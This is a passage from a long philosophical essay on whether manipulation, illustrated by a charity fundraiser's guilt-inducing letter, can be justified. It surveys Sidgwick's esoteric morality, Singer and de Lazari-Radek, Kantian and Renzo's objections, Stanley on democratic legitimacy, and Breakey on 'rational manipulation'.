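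The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick discusses this problem in *The Methods of Ethics* (Book IV, chapter v). He was a utilitarian, a consequentialist who judges outcomes by the total happiness in them. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints the main passage. Sidgwick agrees that people are generally happier if everyone tells the truth, keeps promises and obeys the law, but he thinks someone who looked only at consequences would often find exceptions. He thinks a community of enlightened utilitarians could accept these exceptions openly, but in his own community, announcing them might do more harm by weakening ordinary morality than good by improving it.

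A utilitarian therefore has to consider who will hear his advice or copy his example. Sidgwick draws four conclusions:

1. It may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly.
2. It may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others.
3. It may be right to do something in comparative secrecy that it would be wrong to do in front of the world.
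4. If perfect secrecy is likely, it may be right to do something that it would be wrong to recommend even in private.

Philosophers call this idea "esoteric morality". For a consequentialist, secrecy can decide whether a method is right. In the calculation for the fundraiser's shorter list, the manipulative letter was the worse choice only if the risk of exposure was high enough.

Sidgwick admitted that his conclusions were paradoxical. Most people believe that secrecy can't make a bad action good, and he thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for them to go on believing it. He concluded, in a published book, that the opposite opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

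### A general, a deserter and a surgeon

The utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend all four conclusions in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), with a case for each. The paper also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013).

To show that it may be right to teach different things to different people, de Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine an officer in an anti-terrorist unit. He trains a hand-picked group to break terrorists psychologically to prevent attacks. He orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely because he can't trust them to use such methods only when necessary. De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave open whether anyone could find people reliable enough for the group.

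Their case for comparative secrecy involves a soldier who faces life imprisonment for desertion. He begs the general not to make his two small children grow up without a father. Only one or two trustworthy people know what he did. The general posts him behind the lines, orders him to say nothing and has the records destroyed. It would be wrong to spare him openly, because the army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers could desert unpunished. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it may still be right to spare him in secret.

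As an example of perfect secrecy, De Lazari-Radek and Singer use a version of the organ-transplant thought experiment in which a surgeon could kill a patient during a delicate brain operation and give his organs to four others who need them, without anyone suspecting. They accept that killing him would be right, provided that the secret was perfectly safe and the surgeon wouldn't go on to kill others in riskier cases. They think this seems unacceptable because real doctors can never be so sure, and patients who feared being killed would stay away from hospitals. They would therefore tell real doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

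Many people will take this as a reason to reject consequentialism. The patient dies whether or not anyone finds out, and frightening other patients away from hospitals hardly seems the main thing wrong with killing him.

The general's position is closer to the fundraiser's. His soldiers still believe that the army always punishes deserters, and he relies on this false belief to keep them fighting. But he has to hide only one decision, which very few people know about, while a charity that sent manipulative letters every spring would have to keep its secret for years.

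De Lazari-Radek and Singer don't recommend secrecy as a habit. They think societies work better when people share a moral code and can rely on one another to follow it. Open discussion also exposes mistakes, and elites too easily persuade themselves that their own privileges are good for everybody. Children learn morality in public, so a society could teach a secret code only by training some of them separately.

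Their last reason for openness applies even if nobody ever finds out. Suppose you want your friends to be honest about your work, but they flatter you and you never discover it. Utilitarians who think that what matters is whether people get what they want would say your life has gone worse, even though it feels the same. The fundraiser's readers presumably want charities not to manipulate them. On this view, her letter harms them even if they never find out, though an act consequentialist could still think that six children's lives matter more.

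### Williams and Government House

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind officials who teach the local people simple rules but quietly break them whenever they think that is best. In an interview that the economist Bryan Caplan excerpts in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* (Bet On It), Singer agrees that this attitude is objectionable. But he says people can have good reason to hide a breach of a rule without thinking they are wiser than others or have a right to rule them. The general, for example, need not think he is wiser than his soldiers.

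This answers only part of the charge. De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves say that colonial officials, who discussed their plans with one another but never with the people affected, would tend to convince themselves that whatever suited the empire was best. The same could happen to the charity's fundraiser, who valued a bad evening at £1 without asking anyone who would have one.

Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, also argues that utilitarianism separates the justification of morality from the dispositions that make people who they are. Hare's two levels of thinking put this division inside one person, who must be sincerely reluctant to manipulate people while believing the reluctance is only useful. Williams thought that if utilitarians wanted everyone to think differently, nothing worth calling utilitarianism would be left. De Lazari-Radek and Singer follow the philosopher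 Derek Parfit in replying that a theory can be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it.

### Rawls's publicity condition

The political philosopher John Rawls thought of moral principles as terms on which people could agree to live together. People need to know what they are agreeing to, so he required that everyone could publicly know and accept the principles. Hooker, who accepts this requirement, notes in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that Rawls traced it to Kant. The requirement rules out a principle such as "manipulate people when you can keep it secret and it does more good than harm", since people who all knew and accepted it would be on their guard.

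De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that this settles the matter by definition. The general wants to know whether he should spare the deserter, and telling him that a secret justification can't count as a moral one doesn't help him. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) makes a similar point about egoists, who think they have decisive reason to do whatever is best for themselves. If we refuse to call this an ethical view, egoists can stop calling it one and keep acting on it.

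This is a good reply to a bare definition, but there may be an independent argument for publicity, such as Cholbi's in *What's wrong with esoteric morality* (2020). He argues that because people know their own benefits and burdens firsthand, a theory that some people ought not to believe fails to justify the burdens it places on them. One of the fundraiser's readers may have lost a child. She could explain that £1 is an absurd price for her evening, but only if she knew that the fundraiser had planned that exchange.

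Publicity, the demand that public officials never hide the moral theories behind their policies, still needs more defence. In *Government House Moral Theory*, Kogelmann (2021) says its supporters have done little to justify it.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker thinks it would be wrong to deceive people in the way Sidgwick suggests, even if it did the most good. He imagines a million people who can follow only very simple rules and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. He thinks the genius should follow the simple rules too, unless that would lead to disaster.

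De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this exception against Hooker. Suppose the million can defend their country only if they all learn to stay at their posts until someone orders them to retreat. Enemies attack the genius's platoon. He correctly sees that resistance is useless and runs away, and a television crew asks him why he left. If he explains that he was following a better rule, other soldiers will start deciding for themselves when to run, and the country will fall. He has to lie to prevent that disaster, so Hooker's own rule about preventing disasters can require secrecy.

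They add that Hooker allows even one person's death to count as a disaster. If so, his exception might cover the fundraiser's six children, and his theory would permit almost as much secret manipulation as theirs.

Hooker (2016) makes a better argument, based on blame, in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that people should normally make decisions by following public rules. Hooker says that if nobody should blame a person for following the best public rules, there are strong reasons to think that she does nothing wrong by following them. Suppose the fundraiser sends the plain letter because the best public rules forbid manipulation, although the manipulative letter would have done more good and stayed secret. An act consequentialist has to say that she acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her. On the same view, sending the manipulative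 letter would have been right, even though it might be best for anyone who found out to blame her.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer can accept this because they treat blaming someone as a separate act with its own consequences. Their view is consistent, but it makes the word "wrong" much less useful to the fundraiser's readers, who want to know whether they have a legitimate complaint.

### Asking for less than people owe

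De Lazari-Radek and Singer's case for Sidgwick's first conclusion is about giving to charity. Suppose a consequentialist believes that well-off people should give away everything they can spare. He is about to address 1,000 of them, who could each spare £10,000 a year and for whom 10 per cent of income would be £4,000. If he asks for everything they can spare, 20 people will do it, which raises £200,000. If he asks for 10 per cent, 200 people will do it, which raises £800,000. (These figures are invented.)

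Under these assumptions, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think he should publicly ask for 10 per cent. He should still give more himself, and if a friend who could live up to the higher standard asks him privately, he should tell her the truth.

Whether he is being tactful or dishonest depends on what he says to the public:

- **"Please give 10 per cent."** This is tact. He asks for less than he thinks people owe, but he makes no claim about what they owe.
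- **"Living ethically involves giving 10 per cent."** This is true by his own standards, but many listeners will take it to mean that 10 per cent is enough. If he intends that, he is manipulating them.
- **"If you give 10 per cent, you have done all you should."** He believes this is false, so it is a lie.

The second statement resembles an example de Lazari-Radek and Singer take from a Catholic handbook of medical ethics. A feverish patient asks what his temperature is, and the nurse says it is normal today, silently adding "for someone in your condition". The handbook's author thought this avoided the sin of lying, but the nurse still intends the patient to believe something false.

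The second statement can also be emotional manipulation, in the opposite direction from the fundraiser's letter. The speaker lets his listeners feel more satisfied with themselves than he thinks they should. They are less likely to complain than her readers, but he has misled them about whether they are doing what they ought to do, which they may care about a great deal.

### Caplan's accusation

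Caplan thinks Singer does this himself. Singer became famous for arguing that people should give away whatever they can spare. After debating Singer, Caplan wrote on his blog, Bet On It, that Singer now seemed to ask for only about 10 per cent of income and had never explained why he had changed his mind. Caplan suspected that Singer was hiding what utilitarianism really requires to avoid putting people off. After a reader showed him the 2010 paper, with its defence of secrecy and its verdict on the surgeon, Caplan called it "all but certain" that Singer was "feigning moderation for the greater good".

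Caplan infers this from Singer's theory and from what Singer left unsaid. The inference shows that Singer could pretend to be moderate without contradicting his theory, but not that he does. One of Caplan's readers replied that Singer had merely stopped emphasising obligation.

Singer gives his own reasons in The Joe Walker Podcast's *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023), an interview recorded in April. Walker asked whether the 10 per cent recommendation was an example of esoteric morality. Singer said that it was, if it raised more money than a higher standard. He said the figure is easy to remember, it resembles the religious tithe, and more people will follow it. He would tell anyone who questioned it that they should give more if they were prepared to. He also said he was relying on Walker not to put this part at the start of the programme. Caplan later reprinted the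 exchange as confirmation of his theory.

But Singer also said that he hadn't endorsed the 10 per cent guideline in the last few years, which is hard to reconcile with Caplan's account of their debate. His book *The Life You Can Save* has a table that starts well below 10 per cent for people on fairly low incomes and rises to a third for the highest earners. He told Walker that very wealthy people should give even more, and described the table as a step towards what he thinks people should really do.

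Singer has also been fairly open about his reasoning. In *One World* (2002), which Pomona College quotes alongside Sidgwick, he says that if a highly demanding morality leads to worse consequences, "we ought to advocate a less demanding morality." In *Practical Ethics*, he says we should publicly advocate the principles on overseas aid that lead people to give the most. In *The most good you can do* (2016), a reply to critics who had noticed tensions between his writings on the subject, he distinguishes what people ought to do from what we should praise or blame them for. He could therefore sincerely praise someone for giving 10 per cent while thinking that she ought to give more.

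On this evidence, Singer looks more tactful than deceitful. Still, someone who heard only the 10 per cent figure could easily conclude that giving that much was enough, and Singer accepts that it might be right to let people think so.

### Why believe the speaker?

Suspicions like Caplan's are hard to dispel once a speaker has defended secret exceptions. If Singer said he never hid his views for the greater good, Caplan could reply that someone who was hiding them would say the same.

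Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a charity's drug works, and its director tells her that it does. If he says this only when it is true, she can be certain. If he always says it when it is true, but also says it one time in five when it is false, she should be about 83 per cent confident. If he says it four times in five when it is false, and still always when it is true, she should be only about 56 per cent confident, so she has learned very little from him.

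A consequentialist might reply that he would hardly ever deceive anyone. But he has most reason to deceive people when a lot of good depends on their believing him, as when he asks for money to save lives. So his listeners may have good reason to doubt what he says about the drug, even if they can trust him for directions to the station.

Walker asked Singer a related question, whether trust would suffer if everyone became a consequentialist. Singer thought trust might suffer while only some people were consequentialists, but would recover if nearly everyone was. If a fellow utilitarian promised to meet you at noon and didn't come, you could assume he had found something better to do, such as driving a sick person to hospital, and you would be glad he had.

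This works better for a missed appointment than for a claim about a drug. Two utilitarians can want the same outcome and disagree about how to achieve it. If the director thinks his charity does more good than its rivals, he has a reason to exaggerate what the drug can do, even to a utilitarian donor. The donor shares his aims, but she needs accurate information to decide whether he is right.

The fundraiser can partly solve the problem with evidence that doesn't depend on her word. Readers can look up the price of the drug, and an independent auditor can confirm that the charity bought it. But nobody can independently check how guilty she thinks readers should feel.

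## Why do deontologists object even when the outcome is good?

Suppose the fundraiser's letter saves six more children than the plain version would, nobody ever learns how she wrote it, and people go on trusting charities. The consequentialist objections about exposure and imitation would then give her no reason to hold it back. Many deontologists would still say she had wronged her readers, and their explanations often start with Kant.

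### Kant on using people

The 18th-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means, a principle known as the formula of humanity. By "humanity" he meant, roughly, the capacity to set goals and act for reasons. The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time. The fundraiser uses a postman to deliver her letters, but he knows what he is doing and has agreed to do it for a wage.

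Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender can't agree to what is really happening, because the plan depends on his not knowing about it. Similarly, the fundraiser's readers can agree to pay for medicine but not to let her make them feel guiltier than they should, because they don't know that she is doing it.

Kant discusses persuasion itself in section 51 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where he compares orators with poets. An orator announces serious business but then entertains his audience with a play of ideas, so he "performs less than he promises". A poet promises only entertainment but gives people something to think about. Lemos (2025) interprets Kant as charging bad orators with deceit. On this reading, they promise to engage people's understanding but work on their imagination instead, which treats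 those people merely as means, much as the borrower treats the lender.

In section 53 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant describes oratory as the art of using people's weaknesses for one's own purposes, and says it deserves no respect, however good those purposes are. He says it moves people like machines towards a judgement that would carry no weight with them if they thought about it calmly. He adds that people should not only do what is right, but do it because it is right.

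Quintilian, by contrast, thought a good motive could excuse an orator's tricks. But Kant's ideal speaker sounds a lot like Quintilian's good man skilled in speaking. Kant's speaker understands the facts, has a rich command of language and a lively imagination, and cares sincerely about what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Kant's idea of rational agency is so intellectual that respect for people might seem to rule out every appeal to emotion. But Kant's praise for this speaker suggests a milder view, under which the fundraiser could describe the girl's death vividly as long as she didn't exploit a weakness in her readers.

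### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills defines manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. In her version of Kant's comparison with machines, a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" rather than as justifications for a conclusion. A bad reason can work as a lever just as well as a good one, or better.

Suppose the fundraiser can use her closing sentence either to explain how reliably the drug cures the disease or to ask readers what they were eating on the night the girl died. She thinks only the explanation gives them a reason to donate. If she chooses the question because it brings in more money, she is using it to get readers to donate without giving them what she considers a reason.

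Everyone who tries to persuade people wants their words to work, which is compatible with Mills's point as long as they also care whether their reasons are good. A doctor may explain a risk with a diagram because her patients respond better to diagrams than to percentages, but she would stop using it if she found out that it was misleading, even if patients still responded to it. The fundraiser already thinks the question about dinner is misleading and uses it anyway.

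### Renzo's argument

Massimo Renzo developed the Kantian objection in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can recognise reasons for action and act on them. Renzo calls this capacity practical agency.
2. Manipulators deliberately make someone respond badly to those reasons. The target either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.
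3. Manipulators don't switch off the target's agency. They need her to think and choose, because her own thinking is part of the plan.
4. They therefore make her agency serve ends that they have chosen for her.
5. Her agency is central to what Kant called her humanity, so they are using her humanity merely as a means.

A good result doesn't affect any of these steps, so someone who accepts them has an objection to manipulation that doesn't depend on its consequences.

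The third step separates manipulation from cruder ways of interfering with people. Renzo (2021) points out in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* that you could also stop someone from responding to reasons by getting him drunk or hitting him on the head, but neither would be manipulation. Tom Sawyer does manipulate his friends when he pretends to enjoy painting Aunt Polly's fence, because they decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it. In Renzo's example of doing the right thing for the wrong reason, a colleague supports an anti-discrimination policy only because someone has persuaded him that it will impress the boss.

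The fundraiser's letter fits this argument well, because it works only on people with a conscience. Readers who care about distant children compare the price of the drug with what they spend on takeaways, and because they are decent, they reach a conclusion about the girl's death that the fundraiser believes is false. Most of them have good reason to give, so they resemble the colleague who supports the right policy, but the fundraiser has still used their conscience to mislead them about what they did wrong.

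Renzo thinks his argument also covers manipulation for the target's own good. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He wants only what she had already decided on. Renzo would reply that Irving has made her happiness his end but isn't treating her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends.

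The fourth step seems weakest in this case. Tonya chose to leave, so Irving can say he is only helping her carry out her own decision. Renzo's best answer may be that she was reconsidering, which a person in charge of her own life is allowed to do. Even so, many people would think that Irving did the right thing, but that an honest way to help her would have been better.

The fundraiser can't use Irving's defence, because her letter benefits the children rather than the readers. She might say instead that her readers have a duty to help dying children, so she has only got them to pay what they owe. But a man who owes his neighbour £50 can still object if the neighbour gets it back by pretending to have cancer, even though he has no right to keep the money.

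*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) compares Kantian and welfarist objections to manipulation. Kantians object that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, their control over their own judgements and choices. Welfarists, who care about how well people's lives go, object that it replaces people's choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. Both objections apply to the fundraiser, who doesn't know which of her readers are behind with the rent. If she knew every household's finances and wrote only to those that could easily afford £50, the welfarist objection would be much weaker, but the Kantian one would be as strong as before.

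### A vote won by trickery

Manipulation in politics can also wrong people who weren't fooled by it. In *Propaganda in Liberal Democracy*, Stanley imagines that your town meets to decide whether to allow fracking in exchange for a new school or some jobs. The fracking will probably poison the spring that feeds your well, but the plan's main advocate convinces the majority that it is best for everybody. You later learn that she deceived the meeting and that someone paid her to push the plan. Stanley says you would feel that the decision wasn't legitimate, and that if the town forced you to go along with it, you would have good grounds to feel coerced.

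He compares this with a meeting where the advocate is honest and her arguments are good. You vote against the plan and lose. You may be just as badly off, but you don't really have a complaint, because the town decided fairly.

In the dishonest version, the plan is also bad for the town and the advocate is corrupt, either of which could explain the sense of outrage. To isolate the trickery, suppose that fracking really is best for the town and the advocate is an unpaid volunteer. She says nothing false, but she makes parents much more afraid for their children's future than she thinks they need to be. You still lose your well because of a vote your neighbours might not have cast if she had let them judge calmly. You seem to have a legitimate complaint, even though the plan is good.

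Stanley describes pure proceduralists, such as Rawls, who think a policy's legitimacy depends only on whether people reached it by a fair procedure. Epistemic theorists of democracy, such as David Estlund, value fair deliberation because it tends to lead to better policies. Stanley says he needn't choose between them, since both want deliberation to be fair. But the choice matters when someone uses a trick to get a good policy adopted. A proceduralist will say the trick made the decision illegitimate, whereas an epistemic theorist who values deliberation only for its results has less reason to object to a single trick that led to a better policy. Stanley himself holds that trickery never produces democratically legitimate policies, and that demagoguery is impermissible in a democracy even when its goal is good.

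If he is right, the town doesn't have to abandon fracking, but it should probably vote again after an honest debate. An act consequentialist would want a second vote only if its benefits were worth the risk of losing a good policy.

Cohen (2025), in *On Manipulation in Politics*, argues that manipulation does not always damage democracy. He thinks some of it is neither bad nor wrong, and that even an ideal but realistic society would keep it. Politicians need it to mobilise people, negotiate and keep a state stable, and sometimes to get people to take in political information. For example, a chairman might flatter two old enemies until each will listen to the other's evidence. This seems harmless, and Stanley could perhaps accept it, because the flattery makes a fair discussion possible. The volunteer who frightens the parents makes the discussion less fair, so she would need a different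 defence.

The legitimacy objection doesn't apply to the fundraiser's letter. Each household decides only about its own money, and nobody has to donate because the neighbours felt guilty. Deontologists who object to the letter therefore have to show that the fundraiser wrongs the readers themselves.

### Does manipulation leave people free to choose?

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate each other has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reasoned that manipulation doesn't take away people's ability to choose, and usually depends on the target making a choice. She also argued that autonomous people wouldn't necessarily reject it, because manipulation and deception are common and often benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may require a good deal of behaviour that we could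 fairly call manipulative.

Renzo accepts much of the first part. He imagines that Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasonably concludes that she must kill Clint. In a second version, an optical illusion misleads her, and in a third, Al makes an honest mistake and passes it on. Bianca reasons equally well each time, so Renzo agrees that she exercises her agency as fully when Al manipulates her as when the illusion misleads her.

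Renzo argues that the manipulation also matters if somebody has to use force to protect Clint, because Al's responsibility for setting Bianca up can reduce how much harm she is liable to suffer. In some cases, he argues, only Al is liable. If an optical illusion had misled her instead, none of her liability could shift to it.

The same reasoning helps explain what readers could complain about. Suppose the fundraiser had sent the plain version, but a printing error removed a paragraph and left readers feeling exactly as guilty as the manipulative letter would have. They could still choose whether to give, but nobody would have used their consciences against them. Noggle's theory that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad has trouble explaining this difference, since both groups of readers make the same mistake. The encyclopedia's entry raises a similar worry, that people often experience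 manipulation as a violation.

The second part of Buss's argument is harder to answer, because people influence each other in nonrational ways all the time. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, quotes her remark that "no rational chooser can do anything without the aid of nonrational influences." Every charity letter has to begin with something, and whatever comes first affects how readers feel about the rest.

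But a kind of influence can be unavoidable and still be unacceptable when someone uses it on purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train and can't help bumping into people. If he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the fundraiser had to put her facts in some order, but she didn't have to choose the order that would make readers feel undeserved guilt.

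Even if Buss is right that lovers welcome some manipulation, it doesn't follow that the fundraiser's readers would. Two people who are flirting usually have some idea what the other is doing, and can join in or leave. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people. On her view, deontologists can excuse the lovers and still object to the letter, provided they can say what readers are entitled to expect from a charity.

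### Is the wrong really something else?

Sophie Gibert (2023) thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some right other than a right not to be manipulated. In her view, philosophers have been mistaken to look for something wrong with manipulation itself.

This works well for many familiar cases. If a man manipulates his elderly aunt into signing over her house, we can say that he violated her property rights because she never validly agreed to give it away. To apply Gibert's view to the fundraising letter, we would have to find a right that the fundraiser infringed. Readers may have a right not to be misled, which would cover the false suggestion that they let the girl die. But suppose a reader sees through that suggestion, knows that her guilt is undeserved and sends £20 just to stop feeling guilty. She hasn't been deceived, and people don't generally have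 a right to be spared every unpleasant feeling. Gibert would have to find another right or accept that this reader has no complaint, at least about being manipulated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rights in such explanations should be ones we already have reason to believe in. Otherwise, a defender of Gibert's view could invent a new right for each awkward case. A right not to be manipulated wouldn't help either, since infringing it would be wrong because it was manipulation.

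Gibert's view is not enough to support the consequentialist position, however. Deontologists generally think that a slightly better outcome doesn't justify infringing someone's rights. If the letter infringes a right not to be misled, the fundraiser still needs a justification, whatever we call the wrong.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) raises a broader challenge. He agrees that manipulation is often morally bad but denies that it is inherently so. He argues that none of the features supposed to make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He concludes that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, so the mere fact that an act is manipulative doesn't always count against it.

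Cohen then considers whether manipulation might be bad even if it isn't wrong. He argues that it acts as a "social lubricant", helping people to cooperate, get over psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. A host who notices that a guest feels out of place, for example, might laugh a little too hard at his first joke to put him at ease. If good lives constantly depend on such acts, Cohen thinks it is implausible to call manipulation inherently bad.

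Renzo could reply that the host isn't manipulating anybody. The guest's nervousness was making him misread the room, and the laugh helps him see that people are friendly, so he responds better to his reasons. This would save Renzo's claim that manipulation always involves a wrong, but only because Renzo uses "manipulation" more narrowly than Cohen does. They could agree about the host and about Al while disagreeing about which of them is a manipulator.

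Cohen's own distinctions may make the letter look worse. He separates deception from manipulation that merely causes false beliefs, and considers deception normally worse. His examples of such manipulation are a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and a homeowner who makes her house smell of pine so that buyers will overestimate its value. He doesn't count these as deception because a colour or a smell can't be true or false. But he does count a literally true statement as deceptive if competent readers would ordinarily take it to imply something the speaker believes is false. If most people would take the letter to mean that they let the girl die, the fundraiser has done something closer to lying than to scenting a house.

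### Can enough good outweigh the wrong?

None of these objections has to be absolute. Most people think Irving the interrogator may manipulate Tonya the terrorist into revealing where she hid her bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reason could be either the number of lives at stake or Tonya's evil purpose, which might justify manipulating her even apart from the consequences.

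The fundraiser can appeal only to the first reason, because her readers have done nothing like planting a bomb. To separate the two reasons, suppose Tonya has escaped and only an innocent neighbour knows where the bomb is. The neighbour saw Tonya carry it into a building but is too afraid to talk to the police. Irving could get her to talk by making her feel far guiltier about her silence than he thinks she should. Most people would probably let him do it to save a city, though they might feel worse about it than about manipulating Tonya. If so, a good enough outcome can justify emotionally manipulating an innocent person.

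Marcia Baron's combined view can account for both judgements. In Tonya's case, the presumption against manipulation might not hold at all, so Irving would have nothing to regret. In the neighbour's case, the presumption holds but the lives at stake outweigh the wrong, so he should still look for an honest way to persuade her if there is time.

Threshold deontologists, who think a moral constraint gives way once enough is at stake, have a more definite account of when good results can outweigh a wrong. Suppose the threshold for manipulative charity letters is ten lives, and that saving even one child would outweigh any distress the letter caused. The three main views would then give these answers about whether the fundraiser may post it:

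| Extra children saved | Act consequentialism | Threshold deontology | Absolute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

The obvious difficulty is that the fundraiser must not send the letter to save nine children but may send it to save ten, though the tenth child's life is worth no more than the ninth's. A threshold deontologist can reply that the boundary is vague, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. This reply is reasonable, but it gives the fundraiser no guidance if her letter falls in the vague region.

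A vague boundary also leaves unclear what she should count. If the threshold is ten children and her spring and autumn letters would each save six, neither letter reaches it alone, but together they do. She could apparently make both permissible by calling them a single campaign. It is also unclear how to count the readers. No letter could reach a threshold of ten children per reader, but a threshold of ten children however many people she manipulated would give ten thousand readers no more protection than one.

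The threshold should presumably depend on how serious the wrong is. Killing an innocent person is so bad that many deontologists would allow it only to prevent a catastrophe, if at all, but causing someone an evening of undeserved guilt is much less serious. Suppose six children are dying by the roadside and the only driver for miles is reluctant to take them to hospital. Few people would object if you made him feel guiltier than he deserved to get him to help. If saving six lives justifies manipulation in that case, a moderate deontologist may have to permit the fundraiser's letter too.

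She could argue that the cases differ because you have no time to think of a better argument at the roadside, whereas the fundraiser has weeks to improve her honest letter and could go on raising money this way every year. These differences make it more important for the fundraiser to look for alternatives. But if she has looked and found none, they don't make the six children matter less.

At that point, a threshold deontologist and an act consequentialist might both tell her to post the letter, but would still disagree about other choices. Suppose two rival charities were about to send equally manipulative letters to the same households, and would cancel them if hers arrived first. All three charities do equally good work and would raise the same amount. A consequentialist who considered manipulation bad in itself would prefer one manipulative letter to two, and tell her to send hers. Most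 deontologists would tell her not to. They think she has a duty not to manipulate her readers, which is different from a duty to minimise manipulation in the world.

They might also disagree about what she should do afterwards. A deontologist who thought the children's lives had outweighed the wrong but had not cancelled it could say that she now owed her readers something, perhaps a second letter in which she admitted what she had done and told them they had very little to feel guilty about. An act consequentialist would first ask how that letter would affect donations.

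## If the conclusion is true, does it matter how people come to believe it?

The fundraiser's manipulative letter may convince a reader that she ought to help pay for the children's medicine. The fundraiser thinks this belief is true, so she can argue that the letter benefits the reader as well as the children, because it gives the reader a true belief that the plain version might not have given her.

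On this defence, people argue partly to spread the truth, so a speaker with good grounds for her conclusion seems to serve that purpose best by using whatever convinces the most people. The early Christian bishop Augustine, in *On Christian Doctrine*, pointed out that rhetoric can support either truth or falsehood, and asked who would dare to say that the defenders of truth should be unarmed. The skills he meant include rousing an audience's feelings and speaking briefly, clearly and plausibly. But a speaker can rouse feelings that she thinks the facts warrant, so the fundraiser could use all of these skills in her plain version.

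True belief also can't be the whole purpose of argument. If someone slipped people a pill that made them believe the earth goes round the sun, she would spread the truth efficiently, but nobody would say she had argued well. Argument is supposed to get people to the truth by showing them reasons for it. The fundraiser can still say that true beliefs are valuable however people get them, but then she is defending her letter by its results and can't claim that it is good argument.

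### Keeping quiet about a misleading fact

The defence looks strongest when the speaker says nothing false and offers only good reasons. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks his wariness would be mistaken.

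Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of something.
2. She believes that it is true and that good reasons support it.
3. She knows a true fact or argument that he might treat as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because she is afraid it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

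The fifth condition excludes many familiar cases. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and people buying a car know that the salesman won't list its faults. A speaker who runs out of time isn't manipulating anyone either.

Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. First, he hasn't consented to her method, which works only because he thinks she is being frank with him. Second, she fails to respect him as a thinker, since she decides that he would weigh the evidence badly and secretly weighs it for him. Third, even if she reasons better than he does, she has no right to run his life, and his later choices will be less his own if they depend on a belief she has arranged for him to hold.

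Breakey considers the reply that we already accept plenty of nonrational influence, such as jingles and perfume. He answers that people can expect these and step back from them, whereas Bob can't correct his reasoning by thinking harder if the evidence is missing. Another reply is that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could look things up. But Bob doesn't know there is anything to look up, and we don't excuse liars just because their victims could have checked.

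The third reply is the defence from truth. Anna might say that Bob is better off believing what is true, or that the world will be better if he does. Breakey allows that this defence might succeed in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. Otherwise, he says, we don't normally think good consequences justify violating someone's consent and autonomy, and he sees no reason to treat this case differently. An act consequentialist would not be satisfied with that, because she disputes what we normally think. Breakey says definitive judgments are hard to reach here, and advises people to err on the side of frankness.

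### Is unwarranted emotion worse than silence?

Suppose the charity spends 30 per cent of its income on administration. Much of this pays staff to check that children finish their medicine, so the fundraiser thinks it makes the charity more effective. She expects readers to see it as waste, and she leaves the figure out of her plain version. Breakey is more lenient towards people who write for a general audience, because they can't address every reader's particular concern. But if the fundraiser knows that most readers would want this figure, and hides it for that reason, she may still be manipulating them. Whether she is depends on whether they expect charity letters to be one-sided, as many probably do.

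Making readers feel undeserved guilt is harder to defend than omitting the figure, at least as a way of spreading the truth. When the fundraiser omits the figure, she thinks she is saving her readers from a mistake, and she thinks all the reasons she does give them are good. But when she makes them feel that they let the girl die, they may come to believe both that they should give, which is true, and that they are to blame for a child's death, which is false. If the goal is true belief, that false belief counts against the letter. The manipulative letter also breaks both of Dowding and Oprea's conditions for honest persuasion, while omitting the figure breaks only one.

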